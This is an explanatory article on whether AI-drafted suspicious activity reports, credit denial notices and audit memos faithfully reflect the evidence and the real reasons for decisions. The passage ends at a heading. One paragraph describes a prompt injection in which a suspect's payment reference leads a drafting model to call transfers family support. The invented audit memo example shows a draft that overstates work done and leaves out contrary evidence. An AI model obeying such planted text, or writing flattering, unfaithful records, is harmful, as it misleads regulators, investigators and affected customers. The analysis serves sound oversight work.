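# Faithfulness of AI-drafted narratives in regulated decisions and mandatory reports

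## What does it mean for an AI-drafted report or explanation to be faithful?

Regulators require banks, lenders and auditors to write many documents, and some of these firms now have a language model write the first draft. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next words from statistical patterns learned from a large body of text, so it can produce fluent prose whether or not the case file supports it. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well such prose matches what it is meant to report. In regulated work, a faithful text agrees with the evidence on file, and any reasons it gives are the ones that actually produced the decision.

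### The documents and their readers

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a financial institution must file when it suspects crime. An investigator at the institution usually writes it. US institutions file SARs with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. They filed 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and 464 law enforcement, regulatory and security agencies had access to FinCEN's search tool. Roughly one in ten investigations that the criminal branch of the Internal Revenue Service opened that year began with a SAR. Filings under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, led to 11.7% of the branch's new investigations, and 89.3% of those began with a SAR.

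The people named in a suspicious activity report (SAR) cannot correct it, because the bank is not allowed to tell them it exists. Investigators depend heavily on the narrative, which is the form's only free-text summary of the suspicious activity. US bank regulators warn in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from their joint Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) examination manual, that inaccurate information or a disorganized narrative may make further analysis difficult.

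When a US creditor denies credit or worsens its terms, it must give an adverse action notice stating the reasons or the right to obtain them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two purposes for this requirement. It shows applicants where they fell short so they can correct an error or improve their position, and it makes lenders less likely to discriminate because they must explain their decisions. A wrong reason defeats both purposes because the applicant works on the wrong problem and the lender can hide an illegal reason behind a legitimate one.

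An audit memo is a document in the audit file in which a member of the audit team records the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusion reached. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, lists the likely readers in *AS 1215* as supervisors, quality reviewers, auditors new to the engagement, a successor firm and inspectors. Investors see the published audit report, which the file supports. The PCAOB wants the file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement. Such a reader relies on the memo to know what work was done, and can't tell from the memo alone whether a test it describes was actually run.

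### Faithfulness to the record and to the decision

A draft is faithful to the record when the evidence on file supports every statement in it and nothing material is missing. It is faithful to the decision when the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision. A hypothetical loan denial shows how a draft can be faithful in one sense but not the other.

Suppose an applicant asks for a $15,000 loan. The file shows a monthly income of $4,000, monthly debt payments of $1,800 (45% of income) and one late card payment two years ago. The lender bases its decision on a scoring model, a statistical model that scores applicants, and this applicant's score falls below the cut-off. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the debt payments. If the lender deletes the late payment and runs the model again, the score barely changes and the application is still rejected.

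One draft of the notice gives "a late payment on your credit record" as the reason for the denial. The late payment is in the file, so a reviewer who checks the sentence against the file will find no error. But it did not cause the denial, and an applicant who waits for it to drop off the record before reapplying will be denied again. Another draft gives the reason as debt payments equal to 54% of income. Debt payments were the true reason, but the correct figure is 45%, so this draft is faithful to the decision and unfaithful to the record.

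The two ideas come from different lines of research. Work on automatic summarization compared a summary with its source text. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguished summaries that misrepresent information in the source from summaries that add information the source does not support, and found such errors in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. The systems it tested are long out of date, but the distinction is still useful. The paper also allowed for additions that happen to be true, but in a suspicious activity report even a true addition is a defect if nothing on file supports it, because the bank must hand over its supporting documents when FinCEN or an appropriate agency asks for them. A faithful draft can also be wrong if it repeats a mistake in the file.

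The other line of research studies why a model produced a given output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers often confuse this kind of faithfulness with agreement between a text and its input.

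Credit denials most clearly need both kinds of faithfulness, but SARs and audit memos also give reasons for a decision or conclusion. In its guidance on SAR narratives, the FFIEC asks the bank to explain why it considers the activity suspicious. If a committee files a SAR because money passed through a shell company, but the draft gives the reason as a run of cash deposits just under the reporting threshold, the draft misreports the bank's grounds, even though both facts may be on file. An audit memo can make the same mistake by attributing a conclusion to evidence the auditor did not rely on. Faithfulness does not require everyone to interpret the facts the same way. Bank regulators treat the decision to file as a subjective judgment and tell examiners that they generally should not criticize a bank's interpretation.

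### Plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In the invented case, "a late payment" is a highly plausible explanation because most people expect late payments to hurt a loan application. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case if the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning.

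Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because people who could recognize the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted words, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The argument applies most strongly to faithfulness to the decision, because a reviewer with the file open can check a date or an amount but cannot tell which input moved a score, however carefully they read.

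An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for its use than whether it is perfectly faithful. Even this is hard to determine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Different formal measures can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

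### How a draft comes about, and where errors enter

Investigators have traditionally written SARs by hand, a slow and inconsistent process by the account in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025). Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, cite a FinCEN estimate of 25 to 315 minutes for the final stages of a single report. Software can now take over much of the assembly. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists investigation summaries, timelines and draft case narratives among the uses in fraud and money-laundering teams. With a drafting model, meaning the language model that writes the text, the work usually runs as follows:

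1. Staff or software gather the case data, such as transactions, identity records and correspondence, or a loan application and a credit report.
2. A person or a scoring model decides. For a SAR, the investigator's findings typically go to an individual or a committee with authority over the filing.
3. The drafting model receives selected facts and writes the text.
4. A person edits the draft and signs it off.

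Real systems do not cleanly separate these steps. Naik and colleagues describe a design in which one component condenses raw alert data into structured summaries. Another masks sensitive details before they reach an outside language model and restores them for the draft. Classifiers also rank the likely types of crime, and the ranking determines which specialized analyses feed the narrative. An investigator who accepts the draft may therefore also accept a theory of the case that came from the classifiers.

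| Error | Where it usually enters | In the invented loan file |
|---|---|---|
| A fact invented | Writing (step 3) | The draft mentions a bankruptcy that appears nowhere in the file |
| A fact distorted | Condensing the data (steps 1 and 3) or writing (step 3) | 45% of income becomes 54% |
| A material fact omitted | Gathering (step 1), or selecting facts for the model and writing (step 3) | The draft leaves out the debt payments |
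| A reason substituted after the decision | Writing (step 3) or editing (step 4) | The late payment takes the place of the debt payments |

Naik and colleagues gave raw case data directly to general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models handled simple cases well. In cases with several subjects and long transaction histories, they made up interactions and transactions, even when explicitly told to add nothing, and checking the drafts took up the time that drafting had saved. The account is qualitative and the models are several generations old, so it shows which cases led to these errors but not how common the errors are today.

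Omission can happen before the drafting model starts writing. Many systems that explain a score start from a feature attribution, which gives each input a signed number showing how far it raised or lowered the score. SHAP and LIME are two methods for computing these numbers. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and passed the four strongest drivers for each applicant to a small language model. On average, those four accounted for 72.3% of the total attribution. The prompt also contained the applicant's raw data, but no individual weights for the other inputs.

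In the one draft they audited in detail, the writing step also introduced errors. The applicant had asked for a loan equal to a full year's income, and the size of the loan was by far the largest driver of the high risk score, but the draft didn't mention it. Instead, it attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture, all of which the attributions had scored as lowering the risk. Pratama and Tseng judged that the text would pass casual review. A single case from a small model can't establish an error rate, but it shows that omission and distortion can occur despite a prompt designed to prevent them.

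Substitution is harder to spot afterwards, because the substitute is often a true fact from the file. It can also happen without bad faith. *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, gives "age of automobile" as an example of a scored factor whose link to creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant. A drafting model, or an editor who wants the letter to make sense, could easily replace it with a more familiar one.

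### Who decides and who writes

How to check a stated reason depends on who made the decision. When a person decides and the model writes, as is normal for SARs and audit memos, the real reason is whatever led that person to the decision. The best evidence of it is a note made at the time. The FFIEC manual says a bank that files a SAR should document its specific reason for filing. If the only written reason is the one in the model's draft, a reviewer can check it only against the decision maker's memory.

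In the second arrangement, a scoring model makes the decision and a language model explains it, as in Pratama and Tseng's system. A checker can compare the text with the attributions, though Pratama and Tseng caution that these are "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it". Outside credit, *Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) describes a design in which a SAR narrative may make a claim about a suspicious transaction only if that transaction's SHAP value exceeds a set threshold. This rule ties the text to the scoring model. But if a compliance officer files for other reasons, the narrative can match the scoring model perfectly and still give the wrong reason for the filing.

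Lenders also combine scoring models with human judgment. Under the CFPB's commentary, the stated reasons should come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses the loan, the applicant should get the officer's reasons. If the score falls in a gray band and an officer then refuses, the applicant should get reasons from both stages.

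In the third arrangement, a language model both decides and explains, so there is no officer's note or separate score to consult. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the model generates the decision and the explanation by the same process, without access to information about how it reached the decision, so the explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. However, in experiments in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behavior better after reading its explanations. For the best performers, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The explanations were therefore informative on average, but a refused applicant needs the reason for their own case.

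A counterfactual test comes closer to checking the explanation of a single decision. The tester changes a stated fact or reason, runs the decision again and checks whether the result changes as the explanation implies. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with quiz questions. In one question, a model choosing among six films ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* on the grounds that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence supplying a death, the model switched to that film. Adding an unrelated sentence of about the same length left the choice unchanged. The stated reason therefore affected the choice on that question, though results across the whole study were mixed.

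## What must a suspicious activity report say, and what goes wrong when AI drafts it?

### When a US bank must file

A US bank must file a SAR when a transaction involves or adds up to at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that something is wrong with it. The federal rule for banks, eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, gives three grounds:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to hide where it came from.
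- The customer is trying to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

These grounds require suspicion, not proof, so a faithful narrative has to convey how strong the suspicion is as well as the facts behind it. A bank can rely on the last ground only after considering the background and possible purpose of the transaction, so innocent explanations are also part of the case.

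The bank must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify a report. If it had no suspect on that day, it may take another 30 days to identify one. For an ongoing laundering scheme or anything else that needs immediate attention, it must also telephone law enforcement. It must keep a copy of the SAR and the supporting documents for five years, and identify those documents as supporting the report. Under the rule, they count as filed with the SAR. In principle, then, someone could check every SAR's narrative against a defined body of evidence.

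Few people are allowed to make that check. A bank and its directors, officers, employees and agents may not disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal that one exists. If a court subpoenas a SAR, the bank must refuse to produce it and notify FinCEN. A bank that uses an outside company's drafting model must therefore consider who can read the drafts. The underlying transactions and documents are less restricted, and a bank may share them with another institution when the two prepare a joint report.

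The rule also protects the bank and its staff from liability to anyone for filing a SAR, or for not telling the customer about it, as far as the underlying statute allows. Failing to file a required report may violate the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank that is unsure therefore has good reason to file, and drafting software reduces the work of writing each report, which is one of the few deterrents to filing.

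### What the narrative must cover

FinCEN (2003) told filers to answer five questions in the narrative (who, what, when, where and why) and to explain how the activity worked. Bank examiners still use the same list. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical examples of inadequate drafts.

| Element | What FinCEN asks for | A draft that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Every suspect, with occupation, addresses, identification numbers and known relationships | Names the account holder but not the relative who made half the deposits |
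| What | The instruments used, the accounts affected, and the source and destination of the money | Describes cash deposits but not the wire transfers that followed |
| When | The date the bank first noticed the activity, how long it lasted, and individual dates and amounts | Gives only a three-month total |
| Where | The branches involved and any foreign jurisdiction | Says the money went "overseas" |
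| Why | Why the activity is unusual for this customer, compared with similar customers | Lists warning signs that would fit any cash business |
| How | The method, described accurately and in a logical order | Calls the pattern "layering" without describing a transaction |

FinCEN suggests that the narrative have an introduction that summarizes the suspicion and any earlier reports, a body that sets out the facts in date order, and a conclusion that covers follow-up steps such as closing the account. In 2003 it told banks to leave out tables and attachments because staff typed the narratives into the database by hand. The FFIEC now lets a bank attach one spreadsheet of up to a megabyte for transactions too numerous to describe. The bank keeps any other supporting documents and should describe them in the narrative.

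One of FinCEN's sample narratives shows how much detail the agency expects. In it, a bank suspects a grocery store and its owner of splitting up cash deposits to avoid a federal report. Over about two months, the owner also sent nine wires of $25,000 each to a building supply company in Dubai. The bank gives account numbers and date ranges, and explains that the activity did not fit what it expected of the store or the activity of similar stores nearby.

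FinCEN labels this example "sufficient and complete", but its deposit figures contradict each other. It lists the store's 33 deposits as between $4,446 and $9,729 each, then lists 22 of those same deposits as between $9,150 and $9,980. FinCEN made up some of its samples and took others from real reports, with identifying details removed. Editing may therefore have introduced the error, but the people who chose the example as a model still missed it.

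Human investigators also write flawed narratives. In the same guidance, FinCEN complained that some narratives were incomplete, incorrect or disorganized, and that filers had left others blank. In later advice on common errors, FinCEN listed incomplete narratives first among three areas where filers needed to improve. A fair test of AI drafting would compare its errors with those investigators make on similar cases.

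### What regulators have said since

In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other US financial regulators published answers to four questions about SARs, which clarify existing duties without changing them. Neither the answers nor the bank rule mentions AI. The rule requires the bank to report, regardless of who or what writes the first draft.

Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and "structuring" means arranging transactions to evade that report. FinCEN and the other regulators said that transactions near $10,000 don't require a SAR on their own. The bank needs to know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid the cash report. If a file shows only six deposits of $9,500, a draft stating that "the customer structured cash deposits" has every amount right but claims a purpose that the file does not establish.

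Under another answer, banks do not have to review a customer separately after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued. A bank that chooses to follow FinCEN's schedule for continuing activity files its first report by day 30 and a second, covering the 90 days after the first filing, by day 150. A drafting model with access to the earlier narrative could easily carry old totals into the new period, where they would be wrong even though they match a document on file.

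The regulators also confirmed that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file. If it chooses to, "a short, concise statement" will usually do, though a complex case may call for more. This saves work but leaves little evidence of why the bank decided not to file. If a language model writes the statement, a later reviewer may have nothing to check it against.

When FinCEN (2025) announced the answers, the Treasury said it wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity". AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency and anti-money-laundering regulator, has made a similar point about AI. Its deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, warned in December 2025 that it did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports with a lot of data but little intelligence value, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated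 suspicious activity*. Miller also said that banks might be filing large numbers of reports just to avoid penalties. Industry sources said that AUSTRAC officials had met several banks to urge more careful use of AI, and had privately reprimanded one major bank.

The account of the reprimand is second-hand and doesn't identify the bank or what was wrong with its reports. Miller's own words were milder than the headline. Miller said banks were leaning towards fewer and better reports, and that AUSTRAC would need to look at any bank that used AI just to increase volume. The complaint was about low-value reports, and no one in the published remarks accuses a bank of filing invented facts.

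AUSTRAC's later statements fit that reading. In *Cost to small business* (2026), a briefing for parliamentary hearings in February, the agency said it had offered ministers a plan to cut the number of reports that add little to intelligence. But it has also criticized wealth management businesses, 98% of which filed no suspicious matter reports (the Australian equivalent of SARs) in 2025.

In an update to its drafting guide, AUSTRAC asked filers to stop writing in capital letters, partly because capitals interfere with software that picks out names and matches keywords. Because software processes these narratives, an invented name or a mistyped account number could produce a false match before an analyst looks at the report.

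### A sentence about payments that did not exist

Abolfadl (2026), in *KONTOGRAPH*, documented a case in which generated text cited evidence the system did not have. KONTOGRAPH is a research system that screens instant euro payments for money laundering and, when it raises an alert, drafts a bilingual passage for a suspicious activity report. Abolfadl tested it on about 1.56 million simulated payments. A fixed template, not a language model, produced the faulty wording.

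The passage starts from a counterfactual, a change to the case that would have brought the score below the alert threshold. Some counterfactuals remove particular payments. For example, the system might show that the alert would disappear without two named transfers. Others change an aggregate indicator, such as the number of payments an account made in a day, and don't identify any payment.

KONTOGRAPH used one template for counterfactuals about payments and about indicators. The wording only made sense when there were payments to list, so when the counterfactual concerned an indicator, the system wrote "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s): " with nothing after the colon. The counterfactual itself may well have been sound, but the template misstated it by presenting a statement about an indicator as one about transactions.

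Abolfadl fixed the generator so that it checks the type of counterfactual and uses separate wording for each type. For an indicator, it now writes that the finding concerns no identified transaction and "does not on its own identify conduct to report". The second point matters because an unusual indicator may justify a closer look at an account without giving an investigator anything to put in a SAR.

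This is one error in a system that has never handled real bank traffic, so it can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen. Abolfadl nonetheless calls the failure "characteristic rather than incidental", and there is reason to agree. The zero made this sentence easy to spot. A language model that received the same empty list might write "several related payments", which reads better and is harder to catch. The general-purpose models that Naik and colleagues tested did invent transactions. A drafting model's input needs to specify which kind of finding it is describing, and its instructions need to allow it to write that no transaction supports the finding.

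Abolfadl also found that converting a scoring model to another file format could lead a narrative to explain the wrong decision. The study ran the original and converted models on 303,129 test payments. The average score changed by less than one ten-millionth, but the alert threshold was so low, at about 0.0004, that rounding differences raised the number of alerts by 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232. If a bank raised alerts with the converted model and explained them with the original, some narratives would give reasons for alerts that the original would not have raised.

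KONTOGRAPH guards against this by keeping the original model in service. It also logs every decision with the model version and the explanation shown at the time, so nobody has to reconstruct the reasons later.

### How Co-Investigator AI drafts a report

Co-Investigator AI, the system that Naik and colleagues designed after their tests of general-purpose models, divides drafting among several "agents", meaning programs that each carry out one part of the job. It works through a case as follows:

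1. Software condenses the alert data and masks sensitive details, and classifiers rank the likely types of crime, such as elder exploitation or money mule schemes.
2. A planning agent uses the ranking to choose among seven specialist agents. One looks for unusual payment volumes, for example, and another looks for links to high-risk countries.
3. A further agent can search news reports, sanctions lists and regulatory notices for outside information.
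4. A narrative agent writes the draft, setting out its reasoning and attaching confidence scores.
5. A validation agent checks the draft and flags problems.
6. An investigator edits the draft, and the system uses the edits to improve later ones.

Besides reading for style, the validation agent compares amounts, date ranges, places and identities in the draft with the data from step 1. It also applies fixed rules to find mismatches between the draft and what the specialist agents reported, including findings the draft left out. A check like this could catch the 54% that should have been 45% in the invented loan file.

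The validation agent can't catch every error, because it depends on the same inputs as the draft. If the software drops a transaction in step 1, the transaction will be missing from both the draft and the data used to check it. The agent also compares each draft with earlier approved narratives for consistency. That could help with structure, but it could also make an unusual case read like a familiar one.

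### What the evaluation measured

Naik and colleagues evaluated the system in two ways. During development, they compared its drafts with narratives investigators had written for the same purpose. Fixed rules and a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the dates, amounts and subjects in the introduction, and how closely the body matched the investigators' text on seven aspects. The paper describes the results only as consistently high.

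Such a score measures how closely a draft resembles a human narrative. If the investigator left out an important transfer, a draft that also omits it loses no points, and a draft that correctly includes it may score lower. The method works well for quickly checking whether a new version of the software is worse than the last, but it does not establish that a draft agrees with the evidence.

For the second evaluation, six experienced investigators at one financial technology company rated drafts from 1 to 5. The paper's main results are that drafts were 70% complete and saved about 61% of investigators' time. Both figures are average ratings converted to percentages, 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 out of 5 for efficiency. The paper does not report that anyone timed the work or counted the required elements in each draft.

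The conversion also inflates the scores. Because the lowest possible rating is 1, a draft that every investigator considered worthless would still score 20%. If the lowest rating counted as zero, completeness would be 63% and efficiency about 52%. The paper similarly credits the module that detects unusual locations with "perfect accuracy" because investigators gave it an average rating of 5, the highest possible. That rating does not show that the module found every unusual location and raised no false alarms.

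Experienced investigators rated the drafts moderately useful, and they scored the detection of unusual locations well above the handling of financial transactions (3.50), which matters more to most narratives. But Naik and colleagues don't report how many facts were invented, distorted or missing in the drafts or in the investigators' own narratives, or how many errors the validation agent catches. Their statement that language models often hallucinate more than 20–30% of the time comes from another publication on language models in general, so it isn't an error rate for SAR drafts.

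### What such evaluations leave out

Other published systems have similar gaps. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related work. None of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation reported how long a single decision took, what it cost in dollars, or whether the system's stated confidence matched how often it was right.

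Gabani counted only three of the 18 as containing evidence about people using or reviewing the output, and the ratings of Co-Investigator AI did not qualify. One of the three was the FAA Framework, which investigates credit card fraud. Its developers assessed 500 investigations for the relevance of the evidence and the logic of the conclusions, which is far more case-level evidence than Naik and colleagues provide. However, the developers did not report dollar costs or test the system against deliberate attacks.

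Gabani asks for controlled evidence of how a language model affects reviewers' work to support any claim that it helps them. For SARs, this could mean giving investigators comparable cases with and without AI drafts, then measuring the errors in the finished reports and the total time spent, including review. Systems that write case narratives also need tests of completeness, agreement with the evidence, and whether investigators trust the drafts too readily.

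Prompt injection deserves more attention than it has received. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in text that a language model will read, and the model follows it. A case file contains text that the suspect may have written, such as payment references and messages to the bank, and Co-Investigator AI has an agent that reads this material. A suspect could use a payment reference to tell the model to describe the transfers as family support. Gabani cites a public competition in which all 13 advanced models tested were vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. Naik and colleagues report no such test.

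Gabani also proposes a minimum checklist for deploying such a system. It covers speed, cost, the threshold for automatic action, whether evidence supports the stated reasons, and resistance to attack. A SAR drafting system could meet all five requirements and still omit important reasons and facts, because the evidence check covers only the reasons stated in the draft. A bank would have to add a check for completeness.

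Gabani worked alone on the survey, so no second reader checked how each source was classified. The counts stop at May 2026. Gabani also searched more deliberately for production evidence on moderation than on fraud. Some of the missing evidence probably exists inside companies that do not want to show criminals how their defenses work.

### Omission and overstated suspicion

Omissions from a SAR are harder to detect than invented facts, though most discussion of AI errors concerns invention. An invented transaction is serious, but an agency that asks for the supporting documents will see that none of them mentions it. If the SAR leaves out a second account, an investigator who does not otherwise know about the account has no reason to ask for its records.

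The narrative in FinCEN's grocery store example describes cash deposited below the reporting threshold and nine wires that sent large sums to Dubai. If it left out the wires, it would describe only a shopkeeper with a lot of cash. In its guidance, FinCEN asks banks that see structured deposits followed by outgoing wires to describe both. A check for unsupported statements would miss the omission, because every sentence in the shorter version would be true.

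Omission can also harm the customer. Suppose the owner had shown the bank invoices for building materials, and the draft left them out. That explanation could remove the grounds for suspicion, since one of the three grounds for filing applies only when the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. Even if the bank still had good cause to file, the agency reading the report should know what the customer said.

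Co-Investigator AI seems more likely to miss a fact that suggests an innocent explanation than an incriminating one. All seven of its specialist agents look for signs of fraud, misuse or other risk, and Naik and colleagues describe none that looks for innocent explanations. The validation agent then checks that the draft reflects what the specialists found and includes required elements such as negative news. A draft that contains everything that counts against the customer could therefore pass as complete, even if it omits facts in the customer's favor. An investigator may add those facts, but only if they notice the omission.

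A draft can overstate suspicion even when its facts are complete. Writing "structured" instead of "made several deposits below $10,000" adds a claim about the customer's intent. "Linked to a sanctioned country" may describe a single payment to a relative. Such phrases bring the report closer to an accusation that the customer has no chance to answer. The bank may also close the account if it treats its own draft as stronger evidence than it is.

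Investigators are also worse off when every report sounds urgent, because they use the narrative to decide which cases to pursue and cannot do that if weak and strong suspicions appear in the same confident language. AUSTRAC, which receives such reports, describes much the same problem when it complains about data-heavy reports with little intelligence value. A useful test of a drafting model would therefore include cases that warrant only mild suspicion and cases with a credible innocent explanation, and would score whether the draft presents them that way.

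No public error rate exists for the SARs that banks have filed, whether people or language models drafted them, because SARs are confidential. Outside researchers cannot obtain the reports to compare them with the case files. Government agencies may disclose a SAR only when their official duties require it, and the rule excludes requests for non-public information and requests for use in private lawsuits.

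FinCEN and the bank examiners are better placed to check AI-drafted narratives, since they can see the reports and demand the supporting documents. FinCEN has searched its database for good and bad narratives before, and published sanitized examples in 2003. It could in principle draw a sample of recent reports, ask the banks which ones a language model had drafted, and publish the error rates without identifying anyone.

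## What must an audit memo record, and what goes wrong when AI drafts it?

An audit memo mainly describes what the auditor did, and it may be the only record of that work. If a drafting model wrongly writes that the auditor inspected twelve invoices, there may be nothing on file to contradict it. A SAR is mainly about the customer's activity, and the bank has transaction records of that whether or not anyone writes the report. A SAR can also mention the investigator's own steps, but the case against the customer doesn't usually depend on them.

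### What the standards require

Under AS 1215, the PCAOB requires auditors to document the procedures they performed, the evidence they obtained and the conclusions they reached on each relevant assertion in the financial statements. An assertion is a claim implicit in the accounts, such as that customers owe the amounts shown. The file must show that "the work was in fact performed", and identify who did it, who reviewed it and when.

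Like the PCAOB's standard, the international standard ISA 230 tests whether an experienced auditor new to the engagement could understand the file. Many countries apply national versions of ISA 230. The Irish version, from the audit regulator IAASA (2022), requires that such an auditor be able to understand the timing and extent of the procedures, their results, and the significant professional judgments behind the conclusions. Under the UK version, *ISA (UK) 230* (2016), from the audit regulator the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the file also serves as evidence that the auditor followed the auditing standards and the law.

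Some of the narrower rules in AS 1215 bear directly on AI drafts:

- **Items inspected.** The file must identify them. For a systematic sample, the auditor can give the starting point and the interval, such as every 40th invoice from number 452.
- **Contrary information.** The auditor must keep any information they have identified that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant issue, and show what they did about it.
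- **Disagreements.** If team members disagree about the conclusion on a significant matter, the file must record the disagreement and the basis for resolving it.
- **Timing.** The team must finish its procedures and reviews before it releases the audit report, and assemble the final file within 14 days afterwards. From then on nobody may delete anything, and every addition needs a date, a name and a reason.

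A team would be most tempted to use a drafting model in those 14 days, when it may find that it never wrote up some work, or never did it. A fluent memo would look the same whether or not the work was done. If the gap is discovered after the file has closed, the auditor needs other persuasive evidence that the work was done. An oral explanation alone is not enough, and having a language model turn it into a memo would not make it stronger.

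In its background notes to the standard, the PCAOB explained that when auditors initial a step in an audit program as complete, they should support it with proper documentation. An AI-written statement that someone completed a step may be no better evidence that the work was done than initials are.

### An example with unpaid invoices

In this invented case, a wholesaler's accounts show that one customer owes $600,000 on 12 overdue invoices. The wholesaler expects to collect all of it and has made no allowance for a loss. The audit file contains:

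- a letter asking the customer to confirm the debt, with no reply
- copies of eight of the invoices, with signed delivery notes
- a bank statement showing that the customer paid $150,000 after the year-end
- an email from the wholesaler's credit manager saying that the customer has asked for more time to pay
- a note from the audit manager that reads "Discussed with finance director. No allowance needed."

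The auditor gives the drafting model this file and last year's memo, and asks for a memo supporting the conclusion.

| What the draft states | What the file shows | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "We confirmed the balance with the customer." | The customer never replied | Invented result |
| "We inspected all 12 invoices and delivery notes." | The team has copies of eight | Overstated work |
| "The customer paid $150,000 after the year-end." | The bank statement agrees | None |
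| "We reviewed the customer's payment history." | Only last year's team did this | Procedure copied from another audit |
| "Given this history and the later payment, no allowance is needed." | The manager relied on the finance director's word | Substituted reason |
| Nothing about the request for more time | The credit manager's email describes it | Contrary evidence omitted |

The draft makes the audit look better than it was by citing a payment made after the year-end. The payment is a stronger reason to expect collection than a finance director's assurance, but the manager's note doesn't mention it. If the manager would have reached the same conclusion without the payment, the memo is unfaithful to the decision even though the payment is real.

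The draft's reasoning is also weak. Invoices and signed delivery notes are evidence that the customer owes the money, but they don't show that the customer can pay. The $150,000 is relevant to whether it can pay, but $450,000 is still outstanding and the customer has asked for more time.

Correcting this memo would reveal that the audit is unfinished, whereas correcting a wrong amount in a SAR usually means changing a number. An accurate memo would state that the customer did not confirm the debt, that the team has not seen four of the invoices, and that the conclusion relies on the finance director's word despite the credit manager's email. The auditor would then have to do more work or reconsider the conclusion, so an auditor close to a deadline has a reason to leave the flattering draft uncorrected.

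A memo can be faithful even if it is written after the work. Auditors normally write memos then, although ISA 230 requires timely documentation. A drafting model might also suggest a good argument that the team had missed. In this case, the manager could weigh the later payment against the email before the report goes out and decide that the payment justifies the conclusion. The memo could then truthfully give the payment as a reason, because a person would have made that judgment.

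Listing the items inspected normally makes a false claim riskier, because a reviewer can look them up. But a model with access to the sales ledger could list 12 genuine invoice numbers without anyone having opened an invoice. The reviewer would find that every invoice exists and every amount agrees, and still not know whether the auditor had looked at them. Copies of the invoices that the auditor marked and dated during the work would be better evidence.

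The rule on contrary information is similarly limited to information that the auditor "has identified". If the auditor reads only an AI summary of the correspondence, and it leaves out the credit manager's email, the auditor may never identify the problem. The omission would then affect the audit itself as well as the memo.

### Evidence that may already be wrong

A memo can match the file perfectly and still mislead if the evidence on file is unreliable. A new paragraph in AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, addresses part of this problem. It covers electronic information that a company received from outside and gave to its auditor. The auditor must understand the source and how the company received, maintained and processed the information, and must back this up with testing (PCAOB, 2025). The requirement applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15,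 2025.

This paragraph would apply to the bank statement if the wholesaler supplied it as an electronic file. A drafting model could copy the $150,000 correctly from a statement that someone at the wholesaler had altered. A memo that records only "we examined the bank statement" omits what a reviewer most needs to know, which is who supplied the statement and how the auditor tested it.

The same amendments deal with technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyze electronic information during an audit. According to the Federal Register notice (2024), they aim to make it less likely that an auditor who uses such software will issue a report without enough evidence. But CalCPA, a professional body for accountants in California, points out that the amendments don't specifically cover AI or how firms govern their AI tools. Firms assume that the older standards allow AI if they validate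 it properly.

In the speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a PCAOB speaker cited press reports that companies were using generative AI to help draft their financial reports and gather information for journal entries. So the wholesaler's explanation of the overdue debt could also be AI-written. If the auditor's model then summarized that explanation, the summary would agree with it, but the agreement would not be evidence that the customer will pay.

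### The FRC's guidance

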